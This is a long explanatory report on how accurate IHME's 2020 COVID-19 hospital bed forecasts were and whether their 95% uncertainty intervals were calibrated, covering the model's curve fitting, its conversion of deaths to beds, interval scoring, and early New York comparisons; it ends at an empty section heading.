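# How accurate the IHME COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts were, and whether their uncertainty intervals were too wide or too narrow

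## What IHME published and how a forecast interval is judged

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) is a global health research organization at the University of Washington in Seattle. From March 2020 to December 2022, it published forecasts of COVID-19 deaths and of the hospital beds, intensive care (ICU) beds and ventilators that COVID-19 patients would need, first for the US states and later for much of the world. With each point forecast (the central number), IHME published a 95% uncertainty interval, a lower and an upper value meant to show how far off the point forecast might be. This report examines how close the hospital forecasts came to the actual number of patients and whether the intervals were too wide or too narrow.

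### The first release and its audience

IHME published its first release, or dated set of forecasts, on 26 March 2020. According to the accompanying press statement, IHME's *New COVID-19 forecasts* (2020), the University of Washington's medical school, other hospital systems and state governments wanted to know when COVID-19 would overwhelm their ability to care for patients. IHME forecast that this would happen in the second week of April. It also forecast that 41 states would run short of ICU beds, that 11 states might have to increase their ICU beds by 50% or more, and that about 81,000 Americans would die of COVID-19 over the next four months, with a range from 38,000 to 162,000.

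The paper behind the release, *Forecasting COVID-19 impact on hospital bed-days, ICU-days, ventilator days and deaths* (2020), estimated a national shortage of 64,175 hospital beds at the peak, with a 95% uncertainty interval from 7,977 to 251,059. The upper value is more than thirty times the lower one, but the width alone does not show whether the interval was wide enough.

The forecasts became famous within days. On 29 March Deborah Birx, the White House coronavirus response coordinator, directed television viewers to the IHME website. At a White House briefing that afternoon, President Trump asked her to explain the data behind the decision to extend social distancing to the end of April. She said that her team had reviewed twelve models and then made its own estimates from reported cases, and that IHME's director, Christopher Murray, and his group had "ended up at the same numbers".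 IHME's *Our COVID-19 forecasting model, otherwise known as “the Chris Murray Model”* (2020) reproduces both transcripts. Birx also told viewers that IHME had built an infectious disease model, but this was not true of the first version, which fitted a curve to death counts and did not simulate the spread of the virus.

*Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* counts the IHME model among the most prominent statistical models of the early pandemic and contrasts it with the transmission models that most other groups were running. Those models generally projected millions of deaths unless governments took countermeasures, and most of them could not predict when deaths would peak and decline. IHME forecast when demand for hospital beds would peak in each state and how many beds would be needed, which probably helped make its model popular.

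IHME revised its forecasts repeatedly, and each release replaced the one before. In July, Murray explained in a Los Angeles Times op-ed, *My research team makes COVID-19 death projections* (2020), why a forecast of more than 208,000 US deaths by November had replaced one of more than 179,000 by October. Because there are many IHME forecasts for a given day in a given state, any test has to specify which release it used.

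IHME's numbers may not have been forecasts in the strict sense. The March paper assumed that every state would have social distancing measures in place within a week and would keep them. Schroeder (2021), discussing the early April model, distinguishes unconditional forecasts from projections of what will happen if certain assumptions hold, and finds it unclear which IHME was offering. If the numbers were projections, a miss in a state that lifted its restrictions early would not count against the model. But IHME used the word "forecast" in its headlines, and hospitals had to find beds for whoever arrived, regardless of state policy. It therefore seems fair to judge the numbers as unconditional forecasts, while recognizing that some misses could result from broken assumptions.

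### How the model changed

Friedman, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models*, were members of IHME's own forecasting team. They write that the model changed with nearly every release, and they sort the versions into three families. With the largest early revision and the end of the series added, the dates are these:

- 26 March 2020: first release. IHME fitted a statistical curve to cumulative deaths and derived hospital use from the deaths. It stayed with this approach until 29 April.
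- 5 April 2020: a major revision of the hospital forecasts, still with curve fitting. IHME brought in new hospital data from several states and changed how it calculated its intervals.
- 4 May 2020: a hybrid. IHME combined the March model with a disease transmission model.
- 29 May 2020: a spline, a flexible curve relating cumulative deaths to cumulative cases, took the place of the original curve. The transmission part stayed.
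- 16 December 2022: last release. IHME ran the model on 15 December with data through 12 December, according to IHME's *COVID-19 Results Briefing* (2022), and IHME's *COVID-19 Projections* (2020), the web page that carried the forecasts, shows no later update. Hospital use was still among the published estimates, as IHME's *Global COVID-19 Estimates December 16, 2022 Release* (2022) records.

The revision of 5 April matters most for hospital beds. The figures come from *IHME COVID-19 model updated with improving forecasts, including for NH*, IHME's own update as reprinted by Manchester Ink Link. On 2 April, IHME expected COVID-19 patients to need 262,092 beds nationally on the peak day, with an interval from 123,885 to 417,672. On 5 April, it expected 140,823, with an interval from 73,390 to roughly 285,000. The forecast peak date remained 15 April. The new point forecast was 46% lower than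 the old one and just above the lower end of the old interval.

IHME called this change fairly large, but its general advice was that readers should not treat the difference between two releases as substantive when their intervals overlap a lot. A few days earlier, in an update that Manchester Ink Link also reprinted, it had made a similar remark about deaths, saying that the point forecasts had shifted little compared with the uncertainty around them. This is reasonable advice for comparing two releases, but overlap doesn't show that either one was accurate, since both can agree and still be far from the number of patients in hospital.

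### Three ways to count hospital patients

Occupancy is the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital on a given day. Admissions are the patients who newly enter hospital that day. Cumulative hospitalizations are everyone admitted since the epidemic began, including those who have since gone home or died. Many public comparisons mixed these up, and the differences are not small. Take an invented hospital over four days:

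| Day | Admissions | Patients leaving | Occupancy | Cumulative hospitalizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 40 | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| 3 | 30 | 35 | 75 | 120 |
| 4 | 20 | 30 | 65 | 140 |

A forecast of 75 occupied beds on day 3 is exactly right, but it would seem 45 patients too low if checked against the cumulative count, and two and a half times the actual number if checked against admissions. Admissions peak on day 1 and occupancy on day 2, while the cumulative count can never fall.

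In a real epidemic, the gap between current and cumulative patient counts grows every month. In March 2021, Becker's Hospital Review listed 494 current COVID-19 patients in Alabama and 45,976 cumulative ones, about 93 times as many.

IHME's bed forecasts refer to occupancy, but the March headline figure of 64,175 beds was excess demand, meaning beds needed beyond those available. It cannot be compared with a count of patients. IHME was also estimating need, which can exceed occupancy when hospitals turn people away. IHME (2020) acknowledged on 5 April that overstretched hospitals in New York could not admit some moderately ill patients. A low patient count there might partly reflect a shortage of beds.

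### What there was to check the forecasts against

In the spring of 2020, nobody had a complete count of COVID-19 patients in American hospitals. On the day of IHME's first release, the reporter Gilbert (2020) published a survey of state health departments, *Eleven states don't track or reveal Covid-19 hospitalizations*. Eleven states and the District of Columbia either did not know how many COVID-19 patients hospitals had admitted or would not say. California normally collected hospitalization data every three months. Washington, IHME's home state, had a weekly count of patients with COVID-like symptoms that probably included many people with other illnesses and counted some cases twice.

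The best national source was the COVID Tracking Project, an effort at *The Atlantic* magazine to collect the figures that state authorities published. By the end of that week it had counted 10,465 patients in 29 states and Guam. That total included 253 patients for California, a number that the state's health department said was inaccurate and that it had never released.

Two weeks later, hospital reporting was only somewhat better. ProPublica reported in April that most states were by then publishing some hospital data, but some gave current patients and others gave cumulative totals, and Michigan and Texas were not reporting every day. Vice President Mike Pence had asked the country's 6,000 hospitals to send daily figures to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had not yet made them public. The counts also depended on whether suspected cases were included. California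 had 2,714 people in hospital with confirmed COVID-19 and another 3,078 with suspected COVID-19, so including suspected cases more than doubles the state's occupancy. Murray told ProPublica that hospital data were "even less refined" than death data.

The CDC produced national and state estimates until 14 July 2020, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) told hospitals to report to it directly. According to *Current Hospital Capacity Estimates* (2020), the agency weighted the reports to account for hospitals that did not respond, filled in missing values statistically, and attached a 95% confidence interval to the result. The "observed" number for these months was therefore itself an estimate with its own interval. The COVID Tracking Project noted that Florida did not begin releasing its current hospitalizations until July 2020, during one of the largest outbreaks in the country.

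The HHS series was erratic at first, but by December 2020 it agreed reasonably well with the states' own figures, and it included new admissions as well as occupancy. Hospitals had to keep reporting until 1 May 2024, according to CDC's *Trends in United States COVID-19 hospitalizations, deaths, emergency visits, and test positivity* (2024), so the federal data continue past IHME's final release. The forecasts of March and April 2020 drew the most attention but have the poorest data to check them against. When hospitals don't report, the observed count is too low, which makes a forecast look too high. Friedman and colleagues said that uneven hospital reporting complicates any test of hospital forecasts, and they compared only forecasts of deaths.

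### Coverage, sharpness, bias and horizon

The statistician Sally Cripps describes a 95% prediction interval as a range in which we would expect 95% of actual future values to lie (Medical Xpress, 2020). Coverage is the share of outcomes that do fall inside their intervals. If a forecaster publishes 200 such intervals and 190 of the outcomes fall inside, coverage is 95% and the intervals are calibrated. Much lower coverage means the forecaster was overconfident, and coverage near 100% over many forecasts suggests the intervals were wider than necessary.

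Intervals that are too narrow are much easier to detect than intervals that are too wide. If 95% intervals are calibrated, ten independent outcomes will all fall inside them about 60% of the time, so ten hits out of ten are almost no evidence that the intervals are too wide. It would take 59 hits in a row to be surprising at the conventional 5% level. By contrast, four or more misses in ten should happen only about once in a thousand tries. But the days of an epidemic are far from independent. If a model puts a state's peak two weeks late, the intervals may miss day after day for the same reason, and thirty misses in a row are then closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty.

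Sharpness is how narrow the intervals are, regardless of their coverage. Narrow intervals are useful only if their coverage is also adequate. High coverage alone is not enough, because an interval from zero to a million beds would always contain the actual number.

Bias is a tendency to err in one direction. Sudhakar, Bhansali and colleagues (2024), in *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, measure error as the forecast minus the observed value, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. Friedman and colleagues use the median percent error for bias and the median *absolute* percent error for accuracy. These two measures can differ widely. For example, a model that is 50% too high in one state and 50% too low in another has an average bias of zero but an absolute error of 50% in both.

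A forecast's horizon is the time between the day it is made and the day it describes. Errors usually grow with the horizon, so a coverage figure for one-day-ahead forecasts gives little assurance about month-ahead forecasts, which hospitals need in order to hire nurses.

### A score for width and misses together

Because coverage ignores width and sharpness ignores misses, statisticians combine the two. In 2021 Bracher, Ray and colleagues, in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explained how to apply the interval score to epidemics. For a 95% interval from *l* to *u* and an observed value *y*, it is

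(*u* − *l*) + 40·max(*l* − *y*, 0) + 40·max(*y* − *u*, 0).

Lower scores are better. The first term is the interval's width. The second adds 40 points for each unit the outcome falls below the interval, and the third does the same for outcomes above it.

The 40 is 2 divided by 0.05, the share of outcomes that a 95% interval may miss. Raising the upper end by one bed always adds one penalty point, but it removes 40 whenever the outcome lies above the interval. These effects balance on average when the chance of an outcome above the interval is 1 in 40, or 2.5%, which is the chance a central 95% interval should leave above its upper end. The same holds at the lower end. Forecasters therefore get the best expected score by publishing the interval they actually believe in, and statisticians call a score with this property "proper". Later evaluators mostly used a weighted version that covers many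 intervals at once.

Suppose a model forecasts that 1,000 beds will be occupied in a state, with an interval from 600 to 1,600, and only 400 are. The interval is 1,000 beds wide but still misses by 200, so its score is 1,000 + 40 × 200 = 9,000. A second model forecasts 450 beds with an interval from 350 to 550 and scores 200. If the first model's interval had been just as wide but ran from 100 to 1,100, it would have scored 1,000, so the other 8,000 points come from where the interval was placed.

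The first interval was in a sense both too wide and too narrow. It was too wide for planning, because a hospital system can hardly staff for both 600 patients and 1,600. It was too narrow because a forecaster who had properly allowed for the chance of a badly placed centre would have set the lower end nearer to zero. Coverage alone cannot distinguish these faults. When the outcome falls outside an interval, it may be right to say the interval should have been wider, but improving the point forecast is often the better fix.

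### An interval for the average or for the count

An interval can also miss when the model is correct, because it may describe only uncertainty about the expected value, the smooth curve that the model estimates. An interval for the number that a health department will report has to be wider, sometimes much wider.

Suppose a model estimates that the expected number of deaths on a certain day is 100, with a standard error of 3. A 95% interval for that expected value runs from about 94 to 106. But actual deaths scatter around their expected value. If they occur independently (a Poisson distribution), the scatter has a standard deviation of √100, or 10. Combining the two sources of uncertainty gives a standard deviation of √(3² + 10²), or about 10.4, so a 95% interval for the count itself must run from about 80 to 120. The narrower interval is correct for the expected value, but it would contain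 the daily count only about 43% of the time.

Irregular reporting adds to the scatter. Murray told ProPublica that death reports dropped from Sunday into Monday and caught up afterwards, which he said "wreaks havoc on our models". Occupancy should vary less from day to day than deaths do, since most of today's patients were also in hospital yesterday, but a single hospital's failure to report can still change a state's total.

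*IHME Model Uncertainty* (2020), an April post on the statistics blog Live Free or Dichotomize, explains that the first IHME model fitted a curve to the logarithm of each state's cumulative death rate to estimate when deaths would peak and how many there would be. *Curating a COVID-19 data repository and forecasting county-level death counts* (2020) identifies the early intervals as asymptotic confidence intervals, which rest on large-sample theory about the fitted curve, and adds that IHME had not precisely described the method behind its more recent ones. For its own forecasts of county death counts, the same paper takes the largest relative error in a county over the past five days and puts a margin of that relative size around the next forecast. These intervals directly describe reported counts because their width is based on past errors in predicting those counts.

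## How the model turned deaths into hospital beds and intervals

To forecast hospital beds in the spring of 2020, IHME first fitted a curve to each state's deaths and extended it into the summer. It then worked backwards from each forecast death to estimate how many patients would be in hospital around the same time. Either step could introduce error, but the published bed intervals seem to reflect only the uncertainty about deaths.

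### The death curve

IHME started from deaths because it trusted them more than case counts. Tests were scarce in March, and doctors mostly kept them for the sickest patients, so the number of confirmed cases depended heavily on how much each state tested. IHME also expected demand for hospital care to follow deaths closely.

IHME adjusted each location's death rate for the age of its population and counted time from the day cumulative deaths passed 0.31 per million people. By the first release, 27 states had passed that threshold, and IHME fitted them jointly with 44 provinces and regions, most of them abroad. For the remaining states, it used case counts to estimate how soon they would reach the threshold.

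The curve itself is the Gaussian error function (erf), which has an S shape:

*D*(*t*) = (*p*/2) · [1 + erf(*α*(*t* − *β*))]

Here *D* is the cumulative death rate after *t* days, *p* is the level at which it finally flattens, *β* is the day on which daily deaths peak, and *α* sets how fast they grow. Daily deaths are the slope of this curve:

*D*′(*t*) = (*pα*/√π) · exp(−*α*²(*t* − *β*)²)

This is a symmetric bell curve that peaks on day *β*, so a state with 1,000 deaths by its peak day should end the wave with 2,000. IHME also tried the logistic curve common in biology, but according to *Appendix B* (2020), the statistical appendix to its April paper, the error function fitted the deaths better.

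A few days of data cannot determine all three parameters. For example, if one curve peaks on day 25 with *α* = 0.08, another peaks on day 30 with *α* = 0.0718, and both are scaled to agree on day 10, they stay within about 5% of each other from day 0 to day 10. But the later one ends with 2.1 times as many deaths and has a peak 1.9 times as high. Death reports are far too noisy to tell these curves apart by day 10, so the forecaster has to get the peak date from another source.

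### Taking the peak date from Wuhan

IHME reduced social distancing to a single number. It counted the days between the death-rate threshold and the introduction of four measures: school closures, closures of non-essential businesses, stay-at-home orders and severe travel restrictions. A day with one measure in force counted as 0.67 of a day, a day with two as 0.334, and a day with three or four as zero. IHME combined this count with the period of continued growth seen in Wuhan after its lockdown and scaled the result so that Wuhan's value was 1. The number governed either the peak date or the total number of deaths, depending on the version of the model.

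In late March, Wuhan was the only place in the data where daily deaths had already peaked, 27 days after distancing began. IHME ran "short-range" versions of the model, which could depart from the Wuhan pattern to match a state's own deaths, and "long-range" versions, which stayed closer to it. The published forecast moved gradually from the short-range versions to the long-range ones, so it depended more on Wuhan for dates further ahead.

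This dependence lessened quickly. On 5 April IHME added seven regions of Italy and Spain, where deaths had peaked sooner after distancing than in Wuhan. It also dropped the versions of the model in which distancing governed total deaths, because they had predicted withheld data poorly, according to Manchester Ink Link's reprint of the update. By its 26 April paper, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), IHME had 13 locations past their peak.

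From 17 April, IHME also used mobile phone data to estimate how much each measure reduced people's movements. The estimates differed by data source. School closures received 37% of the total weight with Google's data but only 20% with data from the company SafeGraph. IHME ran the model with three such sets of weights and pooled the results, which was a reasonable way to reflect this disagreement in the forecast.

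### From each death back to a bed

The hospital stage was a microsimulation, meaning that IHME simulated patients one at a time. In the March version it went as follows:

1. Take a forecast death and draw the patient's age from the pattern of deaths in Italy, China, South Korea and the United States.
2. Put the patient's admission 8 or 10 days before the death, depending on age.
3. Add patients who went into hospital and survived, using the admissions-per-death ratio for each age group.
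4. Send a share of the patients to intensive care and put a share of those on ventilators.
5. Keep every patient in bed for a fixed number of days, and count the occupied beds on each day.

The numbers behind these steps came from small samples. Of 509 early American admissions, 122 (24%) had gone to intensive care and 46 had died, an overall ratio of 11.1 admissions per death. The estimate that 54% of intensive care patients were on ventilators came from two Chinese studies with 104 patients in total.

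IHME revised nearly all of this in April:

| Parameter | First releases, 26 March to 2 April | Revised, 5 April to 26 April |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions per death | 11.1 | a state's own ratio, or a pooled one (7.1 on 5 April) |
| Share of intensive care patients ventilated | 54% | 85% |
| Days from admission to death | 8 or 10, by age | 6 |
| Stay of survivors without intensive care | 12 days* | 8 days |
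| Stay of survivors with intensive care | 8 days | 20 days, 13 of them in the unit |

*This was the stay for survivors in general. In its April update, IHME put the stay for survivors who did not receive intensive care at 15 days.

IHME based the new ratio on 16,352 admissions and 2,908 deaths. Route Fifty's *One Coronavirus Model Offers More Optimistic Projections* (2020) reports that only seven states had enough deaths for their own ratio, and that IHME used the pooled ratio of 7.1 for the others. The pooled ratio's 95% confidence interval was 4.0 to 12.7.

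Besides resting on a small sample, the March ratio was probably too high, because in a growing epidemic many of the patients who will die are still alive at the time of the count. If admissions double every six days and patients who die do so six days after admission, dividing admissions so far by deaths so far gives twice the true ratio.

### Why the bed forecast fell by almost half

When an epidemic is steady, the number of occupied beds is roughly

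deaths per day × admissions per death × average stay in days.

With 100 deaths a day, 7 admissions per death and an average stay of 10 days, hospitals admit 700 patients a day and have 7,000 beds occupied. Multiplying the three numbers overstates occupancy around a sharp peak, because deaths don't stay at their highest level long enough for occupancy to reach the calculated figure. An error in any of the three still changes the bed estimate by the same proportion.

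The new parameters explain the revision of 5 April. Under the March parameters, each death implied about 130 days of hospital care: roughly 9 for the patient who died and 12 for each of the 10.1 survivors. Under the new ones, each death implied about 72 days, if 24% of patients still needed intensive care. This 44% fall is close to the 46% fall in the forecast of peak beds. Changes in forecast deaths can explain little of the fall in beds, because total deaths fell by only 13%, from 93,531 to 81,766, and deaths on the peak day rose from 2,644 to 3,130. The forecast of intensive care beds fell by only 26% because longer stays in the unit partly offset the lower ratio of admissions to deaths.

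In the April preprint, IHME's bed forecast halved again. It estimated that American demand had peaked at 68,884 beds, 51% below the 5 April figure, while its forecast of total deaths had fallen by 26%. The lengths of stay were the same as on 5 April, so lower admissions-per-death ratios are the most likely reason that beds fell more than deaths. Between 2 April and the preprint, the number of peak beds per forecast death fell by 59%.

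Lengths of stay were uncertain too. Epic Research's *Inpatient lengths of stay and number of ICU days among COVID-19 patients* pooled 94,875 admissions to 526 American hospitals up to the end of July 2020. Its median stays were longer than IHME assumed for patients who died and shorter, both in intensive care and overall, for patients who recovered. Epic Research suggested that the disease or its treatment might have changed, so these figures don't prove that IHME's assumptions were wrong for April.

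IHME also used the median length of stay, but occupancy depends on the mean, which is higher because a minority of patients stay for many weeks. For example, if stays are lognormally distributed with a median of 8 days and a log-scale standard deviation of 0.7, the mean is 10.2 days. A simulation that keeps every patient for 8 days would then give 22% too few beds.

### Intervals from the fit: March

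IHME derived its first intervals from the curve fit. It split the uncertainty into fixed effects (quantities shared by all locations, such as the average growth rate) and random effects (each location's departures from those averages). Most of the uncertainty came from the random effects, because epidemics differed so much from place to place.

For a state with no deaths yet, the uncertainty about its curve was simply the spread among other locations, which *Appendix B* writes as a covariance matrix *V*₀. Once a state had data, IHME combined the two kinds of information:

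*Vᵢ* = (*Jᵢ*ᵀ*Σᵢ*⁻¹*Jᵢ* + *V*₀⁻¹)⁻¹

*Vᵢ* is the remaining uncertainty about the parameters of state *i*. The first term in the bracket is the information from the state's own deaths. In this term, *Jᵢ* measures how the curve responds to a change in each parameter, and *Σᵢ* is the assumed noise in the data. Each additional day of death data makes the term larger and the interval narrower.

That is correct only if the true epidemic has the shape of the curve and the errors on successive days are independent. In April, Live Free or Dichotomize listed possible sources of error: the Gaussian shape might be wrong, the distributional assumptions might be wrong, the parameter estimates were uncertain, and the death reports had faults. The March method dealt mainly with the uncertainty in the parameter estimates. It drew random samples of the mean curve, so its intervals described expected deaths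 and left out most of the scatter in daily reports. Outside statisticians later found that far more than 5% of next-day death counts fell outside the 95% intervals.

### Intervals from past errors: April

On 5 April IHME switched to a method it called predictive validity. Aravkin (2020), a member of the IHME team, explains that IHME used this method until 4 May and that it works with any forecasting model because it uses only the model's record of errors.

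IHME went back through each location's data, hid all the deaths after a certain day, fitted the curve to what was left and compared its forecasts with the hidden deaths. It repeated this for every possible cut-off. It then sorted the errors by the number of days of data available and by the horizon, pooled them across all locations, and calculated a standard deviation for each combination. The errors are on a log scale, so they translate into multiplying factors. In the example in *Appendix B*, they imply the following 95% intervals for daily deaths:

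| Days of death data | 1 day ahead | 14 days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | forecast ÷ 3.9 to × 3.9 | forecast ÷ 6.6 to × 6.6 |
| 20 | forecast ÷ 2.2 to × 2.2 | forecast ÷ 3.3 to × 3.3 |

With 20 days of data and a forecast of 100 deaths for the next day, the interval would run from about 46 to 219. The new intervals were an improvement because they reflected how wrong the model had been, whether the cause was a bad parameter estimate, curve or death report.

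The method still had two weaknesses. IHME calculated the average error for each combination but left it out of the intervals, so a model that had consistently forecast too few deaths would get an interval centred too low. IHME also had no record of errors at long horizons. In the example with 20 days of data, the recorded errors stop at 14 days ahead, and IHME reused the last value beyond that. An interval for July was therefore no wider, relative to its forecast, than one for two weeks ahead.

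Most of the record also came from epidemics that were still growing. In the 10 April data, IHME's experts judged that only 19 of 107 locations had passed their peak. The errors could show how well the model forecast a rise but gave little evidence of how well it would forecast the decline.

The method may also have understated uncertainty about timing. Each simulated forecast used a single random number for the whole period, so it was essentially the central curve scaled up or down, with more scaling at longer horizons. For a state with *α* = 0.08 and 20 days of data, a simulated forecast near the upper edge of the interval peaks only two or three days later than the central one. The different distancing weights would have added some spread, but a hospital could easily have been wrong about the date of the peak by more than that.

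### Whether the bed intervals allowed for hospital uncertainty

Both methods produced intervals for deaths. To get a proper interval for beds, IHME would also have had to vary the admissions-per-death ratio and the lengths of stay across its simulated forecasts. *Appendix B* describes random draws only for deaths, and the main text of the preprint gives a single value for each length of stay.

The preprint gives cumulative deaths and cumulative days of intensive care for each European country, both with 95% intervals. Dividing one by the other at the lower end, the centre and the upper end gives this:

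| Country | Forecast deaths | Intensive care days per death: lower end | Centre | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 8,039 (5,416–15,180) | 8.7 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| France | 22,555 (19,455–29,314) | 8.7 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| Germany | 4,957 (3,697–9,379) | 8.6 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| Italy | 26,007 (23,589–31,056) | 8.5 | 8.5 | 8.6 |

IHME's intervals for intensive care days are its intervals for deaths multiplied by a nearly constant number. In Italy, the upper end is 19% above the centre for deaths and 20% above it for intensive care days. If IHME had allowed for even a factor of 1.5 of independent uncertainty in the days of care per death, the upper end for intensive care days would have been about 56% above the centre.

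The estimate of peak demand in Europe supports the same conclusion. *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* gives a peak of 120,080 beds, with an interval from 119,183 to 121,107, less than 1% either way. The peak had fallen on 6 April, more than a week before IHME ran the model, so IHME already had data on most of the relevant deaths. The remaining uncertainty was in how many patients there had been for each death and how long they had stayed. If the European ratio had been as uncertain as the pooled American one, the interval would have run from about 68,000 to 215,000 beds.

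IHME therefore seems to have treated the hospital parameters as known, or allowed for so little uncertainty in them that it made no difference. The March figures also fit this explanation. The upper ends for peak ventilators and total deaths were both 2.0 times their point forecasts, even though the share of patients on ventilators was based on data from 104 people in China.

Louisiana shows how this could matter. The forecast for 5 April was 42 deaths, with an interval from 15 to 88, and the state reported 68, which is within the interval. But Route Fifty, drawing on a New Orleans newspaper, reports that the state had 1,803 COVID-19 patients in hospital, above the interval of 751 to 1,620, and 561 on ventilators, above the interval of 182 to 367. This is the pattern one would expect if the bed intervals ignored the uncertainty in converting deaths to beds, but one state on one day is weak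 evidence, and both hospital numbers also depend on deaths on other days.

### How much wider the intervals should have been

Because beds are a product of three factors, uncertainties in the factors multiply. Suppose the 95% interval for deaths is a factor of 2 either way, as it roughly was in March. Allow another factor of 2 for admissions per death, slightly more than the 1.8 implied by IHME's own interval from 4.0 to 12.7, and a factor of 1.5 for length of stay, which is a guess. If the three errors are independent and lognormal, their logarithms combine like the sides of a right-angled box:

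√((ln 2)² + (ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)²) = √(0.480 + 0.480 + 0.164) ≈ 1.06

and e^1.06 is about 2.9. For a forecast of 10,000 beds, the interval based on deaths alone runs from 5,000 to 20,000, and the full one from about 3,500 to 29,000. On these assumptions the narrower interval would contain the actual number about 80% of the time instead of 95%.

Errors in the death forecast and in the ratio of admissions to deaths may not be independent. If a state misses a third of its COVID-19 deaths, its death forecast will be too low but its own ratio will be too high, and these errors cancel when the two are multiplied. They cancel only where the ratio comes from the state's own data. An error in the pooled ratio pushed the forecasts for all the states that used it in the same direction. Adding up the states would then cancel some of the errors in deaths but none of the error in the pooled ratio, so the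 intervals for national bed totals most needed to be wider.

National Review fairly argued in IHME's defence that April that forecasters had to use whatever data they had, and that a large error would not mean a much better method had been available. That is a good defence of the 11.1 ratio but a weaker one of the intervals, because everyone could see that the ratio came from 46 deaths. Even if those patients had been typical, chance alone would make it uncertain by about a third in either direction.

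### A symmetric curve

In Quartz's *What the IHME Covid-19 model can and can't tell the US*, the biologist Carl Bergstrom, who worked at the same university but not at IHME, explained the model's main structural problem. The model assumed that deaths would follow something close to a normal distribution, falling about as fast as they had risen. They need not do so, because the speed of the rise depends on how people behaved before distancing, while the speed of the fall depends on how well distancing works.

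The tail of the curve is an even stronger assumption than the symmetry. With *α* = 0.08, daily deaths fall to 6% of their peak after three weeks and to about a thousandth of 1% after six. If distancing keeps the average number of new infections caused by each case slightly below one, deaths should instead shrink by a roughly constant percentage each week. If they halve every two weeks, they are still at 35% of the peak after three weeks and at 12.5% after six. The April intervals could not make up for this because they multiplied the central forecast by a fixed factor, and even a factor of three would leave the upper limit close to zero once the forecast was.

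Aravkin says IHME used such a rigid curve because its parameters were easy to interpret, it could pick out a signal from noisy data, and its assumptions made long-term forecasts feasible and stable. The model's original purpose was to estimate when demand would peak so that hospitals could prepare. A more flexible curve fitted to two weeks of erratic death reports could have produced almost any forecast. But when a rigid curve's intervals are based on its own fit, they will be too narrow.

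As more epidemics passed their peaks, IHME saw the problem. Some peaks were broad and some declines were slow, and the single bell curve forecast too few deaths for New York. From 17 April, for locations with at least 18 days of data, IHME replaced the single curve with a weighted sum of 13 copies, placed two days apart from 12 days before the estimated peak to 12 days after. The sum could reproduce a plateau or a lopsided peak, but after the last copy's peak the forecast still fell as steeply as before.

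### The Wuhan assumption

On 2 April, Siegenfeld, Shen and Bar-Yam (2020) published a comment on IHME's March paper, objecting to the idea that any state with three of the four distancing measures would follow Wuhan's path. China had done much more, making masks compulsory in public places, sending medical teams from across the country, screening people door to door in some areas, and moving suspected cases into collective quarantine and mild cases into makeshift hospitals. Siegenfeld and colleagues thought that even all four measures were unlikely to give the same result in the United States, and that IHME might severely underestimate deaths and hospital use. They thought deaths might even keep growing exponentially, though more slowly.

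IHME had conceded part of this in its March paper, where it called its weighting of the measures arbitrary and acknowledged that matching Wuhan might take all four. It could then give a partial answer using data from Italy and Spain, which showed that democracies with ordinary lockdowns had also reached a peak, and faster than Wuhan. But regions that had only just peaked provided no evidence about how quickly deaths would fall afterwards, and Wuhan was still the only example of a completed decline.

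The warning about hospital use turned out differently, as IHME soon forecast far too many beds in New York. The objection to the death model could still be right, because an admissions-per-death ratio that is much too high can outweigh a death forecast that is too low. A bed forecast is therefore a poor test of the death model behind it.

### No transmission in the model

IHME's curve did not include infections, so IHME could not use it to calculate what would happen if people went back to work or if most of a state remained susceptible. IHME had to assume that distancing would continue. In March it forecast fewer than ten US deaths a day by early June, and by July it forecast more than 208,000 deaths by November.

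IHME replied that the transmission models of the time had a worse problem. Many assumed that people mixed at random and would not change their behaviour, which implied that between 25% and 70% of the population would eventually catch the virus. In Wuhan, confirmed infections had stopped at less than 0.5% of the population. This was a good argument against using those models to plan hospital beds for April, but a weak one against transmission models in general, since modellers can include changes in behaviour and had to do so for forecasts beyond the first peak.

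IHME came to a similar view. The April preprint projects only the first wave and calls a possible resurgence an essential area for future work, and Aravkin discusses how difficult it is to use a fixed curve when conditions change. IHME added a transmission model on 4 May. *Welcome to Curve Fit!*, IHME's guide to the original software, now has a notice that the COVID-19 project no longer uses the method.

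## Early comparisons with hospital counts, March and April 2020

The first public checks of IHME's bed forecasts came within a week of the first release. Most concerned New York, which then had nearly half of the country's known cases.

### New York on 1 April

On 1 April Alex Berenson, a former New York Times reporter, wrote on Twitter that IHME had forecast about 50,000 COVID-19 patients in New York's hospitals for that day and that the state had 12,000. *Expert COVID Prediction of 50K Hospitalizations in NY by April 1*, in The Western Journal, a partisan outlet, gives the exact forecast as 50,962 beds. The official count supports the comparison. Governor Andrew Cuomo reported 12,226 people in hospital that day, according to The Washington Times (2020), so the forecast was 4.2 times the actual number. For intensive care, the forecast was 10,050 beds and the count, which The Western Journal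 took from a local television station, was 3,022.

The forecast of 50,962 beds must come from a release after the first, in which New York's demand peaked at 48,311 beds on 6 April, according to RiverheadLOCAL's *As coronavirus cases surge, new research projects N.Y. death toll could exceed* (2020). The forecast was therefore at most five days old, not six as Berenson believed, and an error of this size is harder to excuse at such a short horizon.

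Berenson compared only the point forecast with the actual count, but the count very probably fell outside the interval as well. IHME's bed intervals had nearly the same proportions as its death intervals. In the 2 April release, the lower end for New York's total deaths was 60% of the point forecast, and 60% of the 50,962 beds forecast is about 30,500. The national bed interval in that release was relatively wider, with a lower end at 47% of the point forecast, which would give New York about 24,000 beds. These are estimates, not IHME's published limits, but the interval would have included the actual count only if its lower end was below 24% of the point forecast.

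A simple forecast that assumed constant daily growth would have done much better. Hospitalizations in New York had risen by about 12% since the day before. Two more days of 12% growth would have brought them to about 15,300 on 3 April, and The COVID Tracking Project's *Published data* (2020) gives 14,810 for that day. This method is less accurate for later dates. It gives about 33,900 patients for 10 April, when there were 18,569.

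IHME could have noticed the problem itself. Abraham Flaxman, a member of its team, told Nautilus on 31 March that nobody knew how many cases there were, "but we can count deaths and people in hospital beds" (*Be Wary of a Model That Shows a Decline in COVID-19 Deaths*, 2020). But IHME derived its bed forecasts from deaths alone, so they could differ from the number of people already in hospital.

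### A better death forecast and a worse bed forecast

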